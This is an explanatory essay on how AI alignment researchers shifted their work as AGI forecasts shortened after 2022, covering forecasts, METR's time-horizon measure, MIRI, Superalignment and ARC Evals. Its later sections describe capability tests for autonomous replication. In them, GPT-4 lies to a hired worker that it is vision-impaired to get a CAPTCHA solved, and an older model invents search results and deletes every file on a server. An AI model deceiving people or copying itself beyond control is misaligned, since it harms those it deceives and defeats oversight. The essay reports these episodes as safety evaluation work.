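# How alignment researchers redirected their work after AI timelines shortened from 2022 onward

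## Alignment research before ChatGPT and the shortening of AGI forecasts

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and keep doing it as the systems become more capable. This is difficult because developers don't write a modern AI model's goals directly. They train a neural network by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well on some measure. The network may have learned the aim its developers had in mind, or a different aim that earns the same score in training but leads to different behavior afterwards. In a weak system, developers can look for this fault and fix it. Many alignment researchers worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people, because such a system might hide the fault or resist correction.

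In 2021 most people in the field thought AGI was probably decades away. From 2022 many of them began to expect it within years, and some changed what they worked on. The two shifts came close together, which suggests a causal link but doesn't prove one.

### The kinds of work in 2021

Few researchers published schedules for their programmes, so any estimate of how long each one needed is rough.

Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on idealised agents, and was done mainly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Researchers asked how an agent should reason about a world that contains it, and what would make an agent accept being switched off when its goals give it a reason to object. They hoped to develop a theory of goals and reasoning as useful as expected utility theory has been for choice under uncertainty, so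 that people could state a safety problem exactly before anyone built the dangerous system. Sceptics think intelligence is too complicated for such a theory, and expect any theorem to rest on assumptions that no real system meets. Defenders reply that motion and life also looked hopelessly messy before Newton and Darwin. Even on the defenders' view the work is slow, and a reasonable guess is that it would take decades. Researchers have to find the right concepts before they can prove much with them, and extra staff cannot do the later steps until the earlier ones are finished.

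Empirical alignment, meaning experiments on existing machine-learning models, had a much shorter cycle, with results that came in months and could go straight into a product. In its best-known technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of a model's answers, a second network learns to predict which answer they prefer, and developers train the model to produce answers the second network rates highly. Teams at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic (a company that former OpenAI staff started in 2021) did much of this work. The value of the results for AGI was less certain, since a person can judge a summary of a news article but may be unable to judge a system's work when it draws on knowledge they lack.

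Mechanistic interpretability explains a network's behaviour in terms of the computations inside it, a little like recovering a program's source code from the compiled file. If it worked fully, an overseer could look directly inside a model for a hidden aim. In 2021 researchers could describe some small circuits in image classifiers and had begun studying toy language models of one or two layers. Fully explaining the largest models looked like many years of work, perhaps more than ten, though partial tools might help sooner.

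Governance research dealt with laws, company rules and international agreements. Its schedule depended more on politics than on the research. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021 and the Act entered into force in August 2024, which gives some idea of the ordinary pace. Sudden public attention can speed that up a great deal. Evaluation was barely a separate field yet. It judges how dangerous a model is by testing what the model can do or is inclined to do.

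### What the forecasts were about

A timeline is a person's forecast of when AGI, or another stated level of AI, will arrive. It is best given as a probability distribution, although people mostly quote the median, the year by which they think the chances are even. Several public series of timelines reach back to before 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published her own estimates. The research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. Metaculus, a forecasting website, aggregates the predictions of its users. They were forecasting different events:

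| Forecast | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | AI that makes the economy grow ten times faster | 2050 |
| Cotra, August 2022 | The same, with a lower bar for the AI that would set it off | about 2040 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | about 2060 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | The same | 2047 |
| Metaculus, November 2022, before ChatGPT | One system passes a fixed set of tests | about 2040 |
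| Metaculus, spring 2023, after GPT-4 | The same | early 2030s |

Cotra forecast the arrival of "transformative AI", which she defined on the podcast AXRP (2021) as software with as much impact as the industrial revolution. She made this concrete as an economy that doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. She had no direct way to forecast such growth, so she used a proxy, the date when it would become affordable to train a model with abilities similar to a human brain's. She estimated how much computation the brain performs, used that to estimate how much computation the training might take, and asked when falling prices and rising budgets would make it affordable. Her best-guess assumptions gave a median of 2050, her aggressive ones 2040 and her conservative ones 2090.

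In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT, Ajeya Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI ten years earlier than the one she had made in 2020. She also raised her probability that it would arrive by 2036 from about 15% to 35%, which roughly tripled the odds. Some of the change came from new evidence. Bigger models had kept getting better, progress on some benchmarks had beaten the forecasts, and she had underestimated by nearly a factor of ten how much computation a dollar could buy in 2020.

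But the reason she ranked first was that she had lowered the bar for the AI she was forecasting. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, including scientific research. By 2022 she thought it would be enough for a model to automate most machine-learning research, because such AI would quickly help build the rest. This change brings the forecast date forward even if no model has improved, so reading the ten-year shift purely as a measure of AI progress overstates the evidence behind it.

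Readers also objected to the shape of her new distribution, which put 15 percentage points on the four years from 2036 to 2040 and only 10 on the following decade. Cotra replied that her numbers would probably shift if she reflected more, but that a short period of high risk followed by a calmer one wasn't necessarily a mistake, since the boom in training spending could not last forever. One objector agreed that spending would eventually slow, but said such a sharp drop made sense only if she was fairly sure the slowdown would come right around 2040. Cotra also acknowledged social pressure. For two years she had constantly heard that her timelines were too long and almost never that they were too short, although most economists and machine-learning researchers would have told her they were too short.

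*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, concluded that Ajeya Cotra's assumptions had mostly held up against her critics but that her forecast date was about twenty years too late. It based this conclusion on newer forecasts, which it puts mostly between the late 2020s and the 2040s, rather than on the actual arrival of AGI.

The forecasts in the AI Impacts surveys changed later and by more. Machine-learning researchers' median forecast for AGI was around 2060 in both the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then fell 13 years to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The wording of the question affected the forecasts even more than the survey year did. Researchers also forecast when every human occupation would be fully automatable, which sounds like nearly the same event, and their medians were 2164 in 2022 and 2116 in 2023. The 69-year gap between two similar questions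 in the 2023 survey is a good reason not to rely heavily on either date. The drop between surveys is better evidence because it appears under both wordings.

Metaculus users were forecasting something easier to check. Their question requires a single system to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, assemble a model car by controlling a robot, and reach set scores on academic and programming exams. The robot task makes this harder than AGI defined as intellectual work, but the exams make it easier, because a system could pass them without being able to do a job. Most of the drop in the forecast came around the release of ChatGPT and then of OpenAI's more capable GPT-4 in March 2023.

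By early 2024, forecasts of when AGI would arrive varied widely by source. *Big Picture AI Safety*, which reports interviews with 17 specialists between March 2023 and February 2024, lists the AI Impacts median of 2047 alongside 2031 from a Metaculus question and 2032 from Manifold, another forecasting site. The interviewer asked about AI that does roughly all economically valuable cognitive tasks more cheaply than a human, but participants often called this a dumb definition and answered using one they preferred. Timelines kept shortening. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, put AGI about two years away, and by autumn 2026 some researchers were planning for it to arrive in one to two years.

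### METR's time horizon

All of these forecasts involve a good deal of judgement about systems that nobody has seen. In March 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published something closer to a measurement. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) rated models by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long a skilled person needs rather than how long the model takes.

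METR's researchers started with 170 tasks, mostly in software. One of the shortest is identifying which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person about three seconds. A long one is making a program that tests trading strategies run thirty times faster, which takes about eight hours. To measure how long the tasks take people, METR had professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity make more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. The researchers had no usable human attempts for 21 tasks, so they estimated those times themselves.

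Each model then tried each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure. For each model the team fitted a curve that gives the chance of success on a task of length *t*:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The fit gives *h* and *β*. When a task's length *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. *β* controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The decline is fairly slow, since the lengths at which models succeed 80% of the time were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. OpenAI's o3, which the team added in a revision of the paper, had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes. If the factor is five, o3's estimated success rate is 80% on 22-minute tasks and 20% on tasks of about nine hours.

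Finally, the team plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. According to the fitted line, the horizon doubled every 207 days, or roughly seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Extending the line would bring the horizon to a month of human work (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

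People often misread the number, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts updates, lists many corrections. A two-hour horizon does not mean a model can do whatever a person can do in two hours, because the tasks are self-contained, a computer can score them, and the human comparison is closer to a new hire than to someone who knows the project. When Kwa and colleagues tested real issues from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the models' success was in line with the contractors' times. Models also did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those without clear feedback, but were improving on them at a similar rate to less messy tasks.

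Two later re-analyses examined how reliable the trend is. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times could shift any model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The growth rate is therefore much more certain than the horizons themselves. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. AI ability can therefore improve unevenly even when the doubling time is steady.

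By spring 2026 the best models were nearly too capable for the tasks to measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), written when Cotra was on METR's staff, revisits her January median forecast of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of the year. By early March she thought this was much too low, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 already had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. The confidence interval on that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and in May METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable.

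In November 2026 METR moved to longer and more open-ended tasks in an update published as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing a report by The Information, gives the latest time horizon as about one working week, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months. At seven months per doubling, the time horizon would have grown from o3's 110 minutes to 40 hours by about autumn 2027.

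The same update gives some reason to doubt that a model able to do a week of software work could also do a week of research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training has helped most with work that a computer can check, and much of alignment research, especially theory, can't be checked that way.

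### Why a date matters to a researcher

Alignment research is meant to be ready when AGI arrives. Work that pays off afterwards may pay off too late, however good it is.

Cotra's forecasts illustrate the size of the effect. Under her 2020 forecast, a project started in 2021 that would be usable in 2036 has about an 85% chance of being ready before transformative AI. Under her 2022 forecast the chance is 65%, which reduces the project's expected value by roughly a quarter. That loss justifies dropping the project only if a quicker one would be almost as valuable. If the median forecast is in the early 2030s, the project is more likely than not to come too late, and the case for switching is much stronger. A two-year project would lose very little expected value under any of these forecasts.

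The sum gives unfinished work no value, which is too harsh. Partial results can help, and AI systems may be able to finish what people started. In 2022, Cotra was already considering whether fairly limited AI might produce a lot of alignment research in the last months before dangerous AI existed. A halt to AI development would also restore the time available for slow work. A short timeline therefore doesn't by itself determine what a researcher should do, but it makes slow work harder to justify unless the researcher expects one of these possibilities to apply.

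### Judging whether timelines caused a change

Cotra's own case shows why it is unsafe to assume that a new forecast produces a new job. Her median moved by ten years, and she wrote that she was unclear how much this mattered for decisions. The direction she had taken since 2020 looked about as good or better on the new numbers. The main effect she expected was to be more forceful about urgency when recruiting people. For anyone who did change direction, there are three things to ask:

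1. Did the researcher cite timelines?
2. Did the change follow a change in forecast?
3. Would another reason explain it as well?

What researchers wrote when they changed direction is better evidence of whether timelines were the reason than what they or others said later, because once short timelines were common in the field, they were the easiest explanation to give. Cotra noticed something similar in her own circle, where believing in short timelines probably helped people feel they had been right to stake their careers on AI risk.

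Establishing whether a researcher's forecast changed before their work did requires two dated forecasts, one from before the switch and one from after, and often only the second exists. For example, a researcher who had predicted since 2015 that AGI would arrive within 15 years may have sincerely cited timelines as the reason for leaving theory in 2023. But their forecast had not changed, so something else must explain why they left in 2023 rather than 2016.

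The effect of shorter timelines is hard to separate from researchers' other reasons for changing direction, because several of these reasons arrived together. The release of ChatGPT shortened forecasts, but it also made politicians willing to listen and gave researchers a much more capable kind of model to study. Money and jobs followed. Researchers whose programmes had stalled also had reason to leave them, whatever their timelines. *Big Picture AI Safety* shows how common such reasons were. Its interviewees thought the field had, among other mistakes, relied too much on theoretical argument and long neglected policy, and they were most excited about mechanistic interpretability, evaluations and governance. Someone who agreed with them could have left theory for evaluation in 2023 while still expecting AGI in 2060. However, nobody from MIRI was available for the interviews, so the complaints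 about theory went largely unanswered.

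## The first changes of direction, 2022 to mid-2023

Some people in the field expected AGI soon even before ChatGPT appeared. In April 2022 Google presented PaLM, a large language model, and OpenAI presented DALL-E 2, which makes images from text. Marginal Revolution's *When Can/Should We Pull the Plug?* (2022) relayed a warning, prompted by these and other new results, that AI could become extremely dangerous in three to seven years. *It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022) urged the leaders of effective altruism, a movement that funded much alignment research, to sound the alarm. By 10 April its author had withdrawn the call as rash, but still thought the recent news had shortened timelines. In July Anna Salamon's *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* (2022) reported that various people had told her they were putting parts of normal life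 on hold because of AI.

### "Death with Dignity"

On 1 April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and had worked on alignment for about two decades, announced that MIRI's new strategy was "Death with Dignity". He wrote that MIRI had failed to solve alignment and that humanity would not solve it or even try very hard. He thought the schemes proposed by Paul Christiano, formerly head of alignment at OpenAI, were too complicated to work in practice. Chris Olah, the best-known researcher in mechanistic interpretability, might at best give someone a speculative warning that a model was starting to plan a deception. Managers at the company developing the model would then carry on, he expected, because rivals were close behind and nobody could tell them how to fix the problem.

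Since he considered survival unattainable, Yudkowsky suggested that people work for "dignity" instead, which he measured by the log odds of survival. If *p* is the probability that humanity survives, then

$$\text{dignity} = \log_2 \frac{p}{1-p}$$

On this scale, raising *p* from 0.1% to 0.2% is worth about as much as raising it from 50% to 67%, although the second increase adds nearly 170 times as much probability. A researcher who expects to fail can still see some projects as much better than others. Yudkowsky also warned against desperate schemes. He argued that people who assume something unlikely because their plan needs it soon make more such assumptions and end up planning for a world that doesn't exist.

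Yudkowsky gave no date for AGI in the April post. His pessimism concerned the difficulty of the problem and the behaviour of AI companies, and it wasn't new. According to MIRI's 2024 strategy update, its executive director, Nate Soares, had already written in December 2020 that the research push MIRI began in 2017 had largely failed. In a discussion MIRI published in November 2021, someone asked Yudkowsky how he would reassign the field's researchers, and he replied that he didn't know. The April post is therefore poor evidence that a shorter timeline had changed anyone's work at MIRI.

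Readers took it as career advice anyway, and drew opposite conclusions. One wrote that it had finally convinced them to try to solve alignment, and set aside four days to see if they could make progress. Another would no longer leave the problem to the experts. Others found it demoralising. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish accepted for the sake of argument that humanity was very likely doomed and that the log odds of survival were the right thing to maximise, but he found the framing too depressing to help him maximise them. (In card games, "outs" are the cards that could still win a losing hand.) *MIRI's Death with Dignity but in 80 seconds* reports that many in the community thought the original post was bad.

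The date added to the confusion. A MIRI colleague explained, with Yudkowsky's and Soares's approval, that the only joking parts were the title and a closing answer that pretended the whole post was a joke. MIRI had not given up, and its researchers still chose their own projects. The colleague recommended new approaches to alignment, better ways of understanding models, and teams able to run large experiments if some surprise made the problem easier, but did not tell researchers to leave theory. Some readers still felt that Yudkowsky had dismissed nearly every approach without telling them what to do instead.

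### Soares on serial and parallel research

Later in 2022 Soares offered something closer to a rule for choosing projects. He was answering researchers who admitted that their work made AI more capable but defended it because it advanced alignment more. He thought this was the wrong comparison because it ignored whether the alignment research was parallel or serial. A larger workforce can finish parallel research sooner, but it can't do much to speed up serial research, whose steps must follow one another.

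He illustrated this with a toy model in which alignment takes 1,000 researcher-years. Of these, 900 divide into independent five-year pieces, which 180 people could finish in five years. The other 100 form four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people join. If AGI is 26 years away, the field has one year to spare. A project that brings AGI forward by two years would then cause the effort to fail, even if the project completes all 900 researcher-years of parallel work.

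Soares doubted that money and talent would pour into alignment as AGI approached. Even if they did, he argued, they would help only with the work that can be done in parallel, because extra money and people don't add calendar years. As evidence that the serial part is large, he cited general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, which in his view needed someone to spend years alone rethinking the basic concepts. He added that fields often advance only when a new generation grows up with a flawed framework and replaces it. If alignment needs three rounds of this, he argued, a rush in the last five years won't be enough.

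By this argument, researchers should start conceptual work early. They can leave observing how existing models behave until later, because many people can do that work at once. They also need a very strong justification for any work that speeds up AI. Soares thought that a large share of the people doing such work at AI companies in the name of alignment were causing more harm than good. He wanted more people to work on agent foundations, but he was too pessimistic about the field to want everyone working on it.

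Soares's advice is almost the reverse of the usual lesson from short timelines, which is to drop slow projects because they will finish too late. It makes sense only if there is enough time for the slow work to succeed. In his toy model, losing two years matters only if AGI would otherwise have arrived between 25 and 27 years from now. If AGI is ten years away, the serial work fails with or without the loss. Soares acknowledged that his own median was shorter than the decades in his example, but he expected people to have had more time in the futures where things go well. Someone who believes this has a strong reason to try to slow AI down, as MIRI later did.

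One commenter asked whether building AGI also has a serial part and a parallel part. If so, alignment researchers who contribute only to the parallel part may hardly bring AGI forward. The toy model leaves out this possibility because it assumes the two-year loss. Another commenter wanted numbers, since nearly everything a researcher does affects timelines a little and other effects could be larger. This commenter cared more about the interval between understanding how AGI will work and the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They thought each doubling of that interval might be worth 0.5 to 1% of the future. A critic replied that the interval was probably negative, because companies would build superintelligence before they understood it.

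People also disagreed about which work is serial. One reader pointed out that interpretability has serial steps too, such as finding the right way to describe a network's parts, so the distinction between serial and parallel work doesn't match the one between theory and experiment. Another noted that Soares's examples all came from mathematics and theory, whereas engineering often speeds up greatly in wartime. A defender of Soares's argument replied that alignment wasn't yet a well-specified engineering problem. The objection that most influenced later work was that rough alignment methods might be good enough for the next generation of AI, which could then help align the one after it. In that case people wouldn't have to do all the serial work themselves. OpenAI was already planning something similar.

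### Wentworth keeps to his plan

John Wentworth, an independent researcher in agent foundations, was doing the sort of slow conceptual work that Soares wanted to protect. He studied "natural abstractions", concepts such as *tree* that very different minds should arrive at because of the world's structure. If AI systems form the same concepts as people, researchers might find those concepts inside a neural network and use them to specify its goals. Wentworth's *The Plan* (2022), the second yearly account of his programme, came out the same week as ChatGPT.

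He thought he was on schedule, with seven years of work left. A year earlier he had privately guessed that the work would take eight years, three for the core theory and five to make it usable on real systems. His median timeline to AGI in 2021 had been 10 to 15 years, and he had put the chance of finishing before then at better than even, allowing for the usual delays.

In the comments, a reader asked whether Wentworth still had that long. He replied that AI seemed about one breakthrough away from human level, a breakthrough as large as the transformer, the 2017 network design behind modern language models. He gave a 20 to 30% chance of AGI arriving in about five years, and his median was longer. He thought the most important news of the past year was that no such breakthrough had happened, and said another year or two without one would lengthen his timeline considerably. On these estimates,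 a seven-year programme would probably be too late in about a quarter of cases and have a reasonable chance in many of the others, so his forecast was not a strong reason to leave it.

He did change his target. He had planned to aim directly for an AI that learns human values in full, but after a conversation with Yudkowsky he also took corrigibility seriously, meaning an AI that lets people correct it or switch it off. He now planned to find out which possible targets AI systems represent naturally and aim for one of those. His daily research stayed the same because he expected every target to require an understanding of abstraction first. He also decided to attend fewer conferences and hand over most of his training of new researchers, simply because they had taken up so much of his year.

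Wentworth's theoretical work had gone faster than he expected, but an attempt to compute natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple simulation on a grid, basically failed. A more limited version worked quite well in a network that generates images. He noted that theory running ahead of practice can be a sign that it is losing touch with reality, though he thought the gap was still too small to worry about. His 2023 version of *The Plan* again started with confusions about agency and abstraction. He had not switched to other work after a year of ChatGPT, and he later criticised much of the field for the problems it chose.

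### After ChatGPT and GPT-4

The clearest statements from the months after ChatGPT show growing urgency, but few include forecasts from both before and after its release. In a TED talk in April 2023, a month after the release of GPT-4, Yudkowsky said he considered himself to have failed. According to *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, his "wild guess" was that AI smarter than humanity would come after zero to two more breakthroughs the size of transformers. Wentworth had made a similar forecast in December but was staying with theory while Yudkowsky was addressing the public, so their forecasts can't explain the difference. Part of the explanation may be that Yudkowsky had found a new audience. He told an interviewer that spring that he had assumed nobody would support a halt to AI development, and that he might have been wrong.

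At the end of March 2023, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a young researcher with a background in economics, complained that nobody was "on the ball" on AGI alignment. He compared about 300 alignment researchers with perhaps 100,000 people working on machine learning. By his count, about seven of OpenAI's 400 people were working on how to align systems more capable than their supervisors. The research itself bothered him more than these numbers, because he saw very little that addressed the central difficulty and had a plan for solving it in under five years.

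Aschenbrenner complained that much theoretical work had become disconnected from real models. Christiano was now trying to develop mathematical arguments about neural networks, and MIRI and similar researchers worked on abstract questions such as decision theory. Aschenbrenner doubted both approaches because nearly all progress in deep learning had come from experiments and crude tricks. He valued mechanistic interpretability more, but compared it to doing particle physics to make a nuclear reactor safe two hours before someone switches it on. He thought the most plausible plan was to use AI to help people supervise stronger AI, and found it embarrassing that the field had nothing better.

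Only some of Aschenbrenner's views depended on timelines. He was glad that people were doing interpretability in case AGI took longer, so he would have valued it more if he had expected AGI later. His objection to theory would apply even if AGI were due in 2060. He wanted experiments on current models that reproduce the problem of supervising a superhuman one, and an effort on the scale of the American Covid vaccine programme. He argued that so few people had seriously tried to solve alignment that we could conclude almost nothing from the lack of progress about whether it was solvable. A commenter replied that this was no evidence that it could be solved, and that promising a solution encouraged companies to go faster.

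*Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce* argues that AGI isn't very likely to arrive very soon, and that people should also work on projects that would help if it comes in 20 or 50 years.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

Aschenbrenner soon joined an effort much like the one he had asked for. On 5 July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a new team to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. OpenAI thought superintelligence could arrive this decade. Ilya Sutskever, its co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead the team. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

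The plan itself was older than the deadline. In OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), published three months before ChatGPT, Leike and two colleagues had already proposed to build an AI system that could do alignment research better than people. They did not expect to find a solution that would work for AI of any ability. They hoped to align a system just capable enough to help, and let it work on aligning its successors. The 2023 team kept this idea and set out three steps:

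1. Train the automated researcher, using other AI systems to help people judge work too difficult for them to judge alone.
2. Search its behaviour and its internal computations for signs of trouble.
3. Deliberately train misaligned models and check that the methods catch them.

In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), Leike said he expected AI to take over one type of task at a time. If people still do 1% of the work, and the machine's share takes them almost no time, their output can rise a hundredfold. At 0.1% it can rise a thousandfold. Running experiments would be easier to automate than deciding which ones are worth running, but Leike thought automating those decisions could have a very large benefit because experts disagreed so much about what to do next.

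Using AI for alignment research depends on people being able to trust its answers. Leike told Wiblin, in an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that evaluating alignment research is easier than producing it. This is plausible for an experiment that someone can repeat, but much less obvious for a new theory. OpenAI also conceded in its 2022 plan that the weakest AI able to help might already be too dangerous to use. Leike answered that developers could measure this by comparing how useful a model is with how well it can deceive people or copy itself out of their control. The same AI might also speed up AI development. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* quotes a March 2022 post in which Leike admitted that a similar system might accelerate AI development more than alignment. By 2023 he was arguing that if AI helped both equally, alignment would benefit more because it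 had far fewer researchers.

Leike chose four years because the goal seemed achievable in that time and the results would still be useful if AI progressed very fast. He wanted to have the necessary techniques by mid-2025, leaving mostly engineering, and to have the automated researcher mostly finished by mid-2026, leaving a year to use it on superintelligence. Soares doubted that the conceptual work could be done in any such period, whereas Leike gave it about two years. GPT-4 had not been good enough to help when Leike's group tried it. If AI progressed slowly and no model was good enough, Leike said, the team would take longer but the problem would also be less urgent. If the team missed its goal for any other reason, it would have to tell the public.

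Short timelines explain Superalignment's deadline better than its research direction. Before ChatGPT, OpenAI's alignment team had one group working on current models and another on future ones. ChatGPT's success turned the first group's work into a product effort that occupied perhaps hundreds of people in other teams, and the second group's work became Superalignment. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023) reports a tweet in which Leike said most of the old alignment team had joined the new one. For them, the change was mainly in resources and urgency. The change of direction was sharper for Sutskever, who made alignment his main research focus, and for the machine-learning specialists OpenAI hoped to recruit.

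Leike's group had already used GPT-4 to write explanations of what each neuron in the much smaller GPT-2 does. Most of the explanations weren't very good, but a model could also score them, so the group could measure improvement without asking people. In December 2023 the Superalignment team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, as a small-scale analogy for people supervising an AI more capable than themselves.

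The team lasted ten months. In May 2024 Sutskever left OpenAI, Leike resigned days later, and the company reassigned the remaining staff of about 25. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that, according to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, it never received anything close to the promised computing power. OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for more, and one source said this had prevented its more ambitious projects. Nobody told the team whether the promise meant 20% every year, 5% every year, or very little until the fourth year.

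Five of Kahn's sources said the shortages got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members tried and failed to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman. Another source said the shortages had existed from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and described an approach that put more weight on rigorously testing the models OpenAI was developing. The team had closed more than a year before its first milestone, so its work could not show whether four years would have been enough.

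## From alignment theory to model evaluation and government work, 2022 to 2024

While OpenAI's Superalignment team tried to solve alignment in four years, other researchers moved into work that didn't depend on a solution. A team that evaluates models can start with an existing model and have results within months. If the results are alarming, a company may hold back a release or a government may write a rule. Evaluation appeals to people who expect AGI soon because they can influence how companies handle AGI before anyone knows how to align it.

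Beth Barnes, who had worked on alignment at DeepMind and OpenAI, argued for safety evaluations in a 2023 talk, *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*. She thought that if a company built a catastrophically dangerous AI, it would most likely be because it wrongly believed the system was safe, or because it knew the risk but expected a rival to do something dangerous anyway. A reliable test would correct the mistaken belief. It would also ease the pressure from rivals, because companies could agree in advance which results would require all of them to take precautions.

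People can make that agreement without sharing a timeline. A manager who thinks dangerous abilities are decades away gives up little by promising to act when a model shows them. For this reason, Barnes thought companies might be easier to persuade than their behaviour suggested. She hoped evaluation would gain researchers "something like a year" when models were very capable, so that they could use those models for alignment work. But someone with no idea when AGI will arrive could want such a warning just as much, so a researcher's move into evaluation is weak evidence that they expected AGI soon.

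### ARC and the team that became METR

Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit in Berkeley, in 2021 after leaving OpenAI. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, describes its reputation as unusually theoretical and abstract. One of its research programmes was "eliciting latent knowledge", the search for a training method that makes an AI system honestly report what it knows. Suppose a model guards a building and knows that a thief has put a photograph in front of the camera, so that its overseers see a normal room. If they reward the model for reports that look right to them, they may teach it to describe the photograph instead of reporting the thief.

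Barnes ran ARC Evals as a separate project at ARC. Its early website described it as "largely siloed" from ARC's other work and named Christiano and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, as advisers. ARC therefore took up evaluation while continuing its theoretical work. Barnes switched to evaluation, and Christiano supported it alongside his own work.

The team tested whether a model could replicate autonomously, that is, whether it could get money, rent a server, install a copy of itself and keep it running. Barnes chose this ability because many routes to catastrophe include it and because it would probably appear before more extreme abilities. For example, an AI should be able to make a small change to its own tools without breaking them before it can redesign itself.

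To run a test, the researchers connected a language model to a program that carried out its commands. The model could run code, hand part of the task to a new copy of itself, or reason in writing before it acted. The program returned the result of each action and prompted the model for the next one. If an action was illegal or harmful, a researcher made up a realistic result. For example, when a model tried to send a deceptive email, a researcher intercepted it and replied as the target.

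Barnes's talk included a failed attempt by text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model older than GPT-4, to improve the code that let it use a computer. The model sensibly asked a second copy of itself to find the relevant lines. The second copy searched the file, found nothing, and summarized matches that didn't exist, and the first copy then had to work from that summary. In other attempts, the model deleted every file on the server.

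GPT-4 did better, and in *Crash Testing GPT-4* (2023), an interview with the magazine Asterisk, Barnes said she was struck by how quickly it understood a set-up that had confused some people. Her team had no good way to connect it to the web, so a person followed its browsing instructions. The team also couldn't fine-tune it (train it further on examples of the task), so they sometimes had it propose several actions and picked the best, or corrected a fact it had invented to see whether a more basic fault remained. In the best-known episode, GPT-4 couldn't solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and got help from a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 reasoned that it should not reveal that it was, and replied that it had a vision impairment.

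METR's *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts*, published on 17 March 2023, was the team's first account of the tests. GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude had completed several of the steps needed for replication but couldn't plan and carry out the whole process. Barnes wrote that the testing was "insufficient for many reasons". The models were not fine-tuned and had a lot of improvised help, so the tests were reasonable evidence that these two models could not replicate, but poor evidence of how far a determined user could extend their abilities.

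In September 2023 the team announced that it would leave ARC, and in December it became an independent nonprofit called METR. METR described the separation as the end of an incubation period. It later became best known for measuring time horizons.

Barnes's move came too early for ChatGPT to have caused it. Her interviewer at Asterisk said she had been doing this sort of work since at least the summer of 2022. In *Beth Barnes on the most important graph in AI right now* (2025), she said she had been focused on AI since 2017 and had previously thought it was further off, but would no longer be surprised to see AI improve itself autonomously within two years. She didn't say when her forecast had changed, so it could have been before or after her move. In 2023 she gave a different reason why the work was worth doing. She said it had hardly made sense a few years earlier to ask whether a language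 model could copy itself, but a model could now do the first three steps and fail at the fourth. The same progress shortened many people's timelines, which makes the two reasons hard to separate.

Christiano came closer to giving a timeline as a reason. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, which he wrote in 2023 at the team's request, he said he had been excited to incubate the project because he expected large benefits from knowing what models can do. He thought this knowledge would matter most over the next few years, when most of the risk would come from the possibility that AI would take humanity by surprise. But he gave no date for AGI, and he was writing about a year after the project began.

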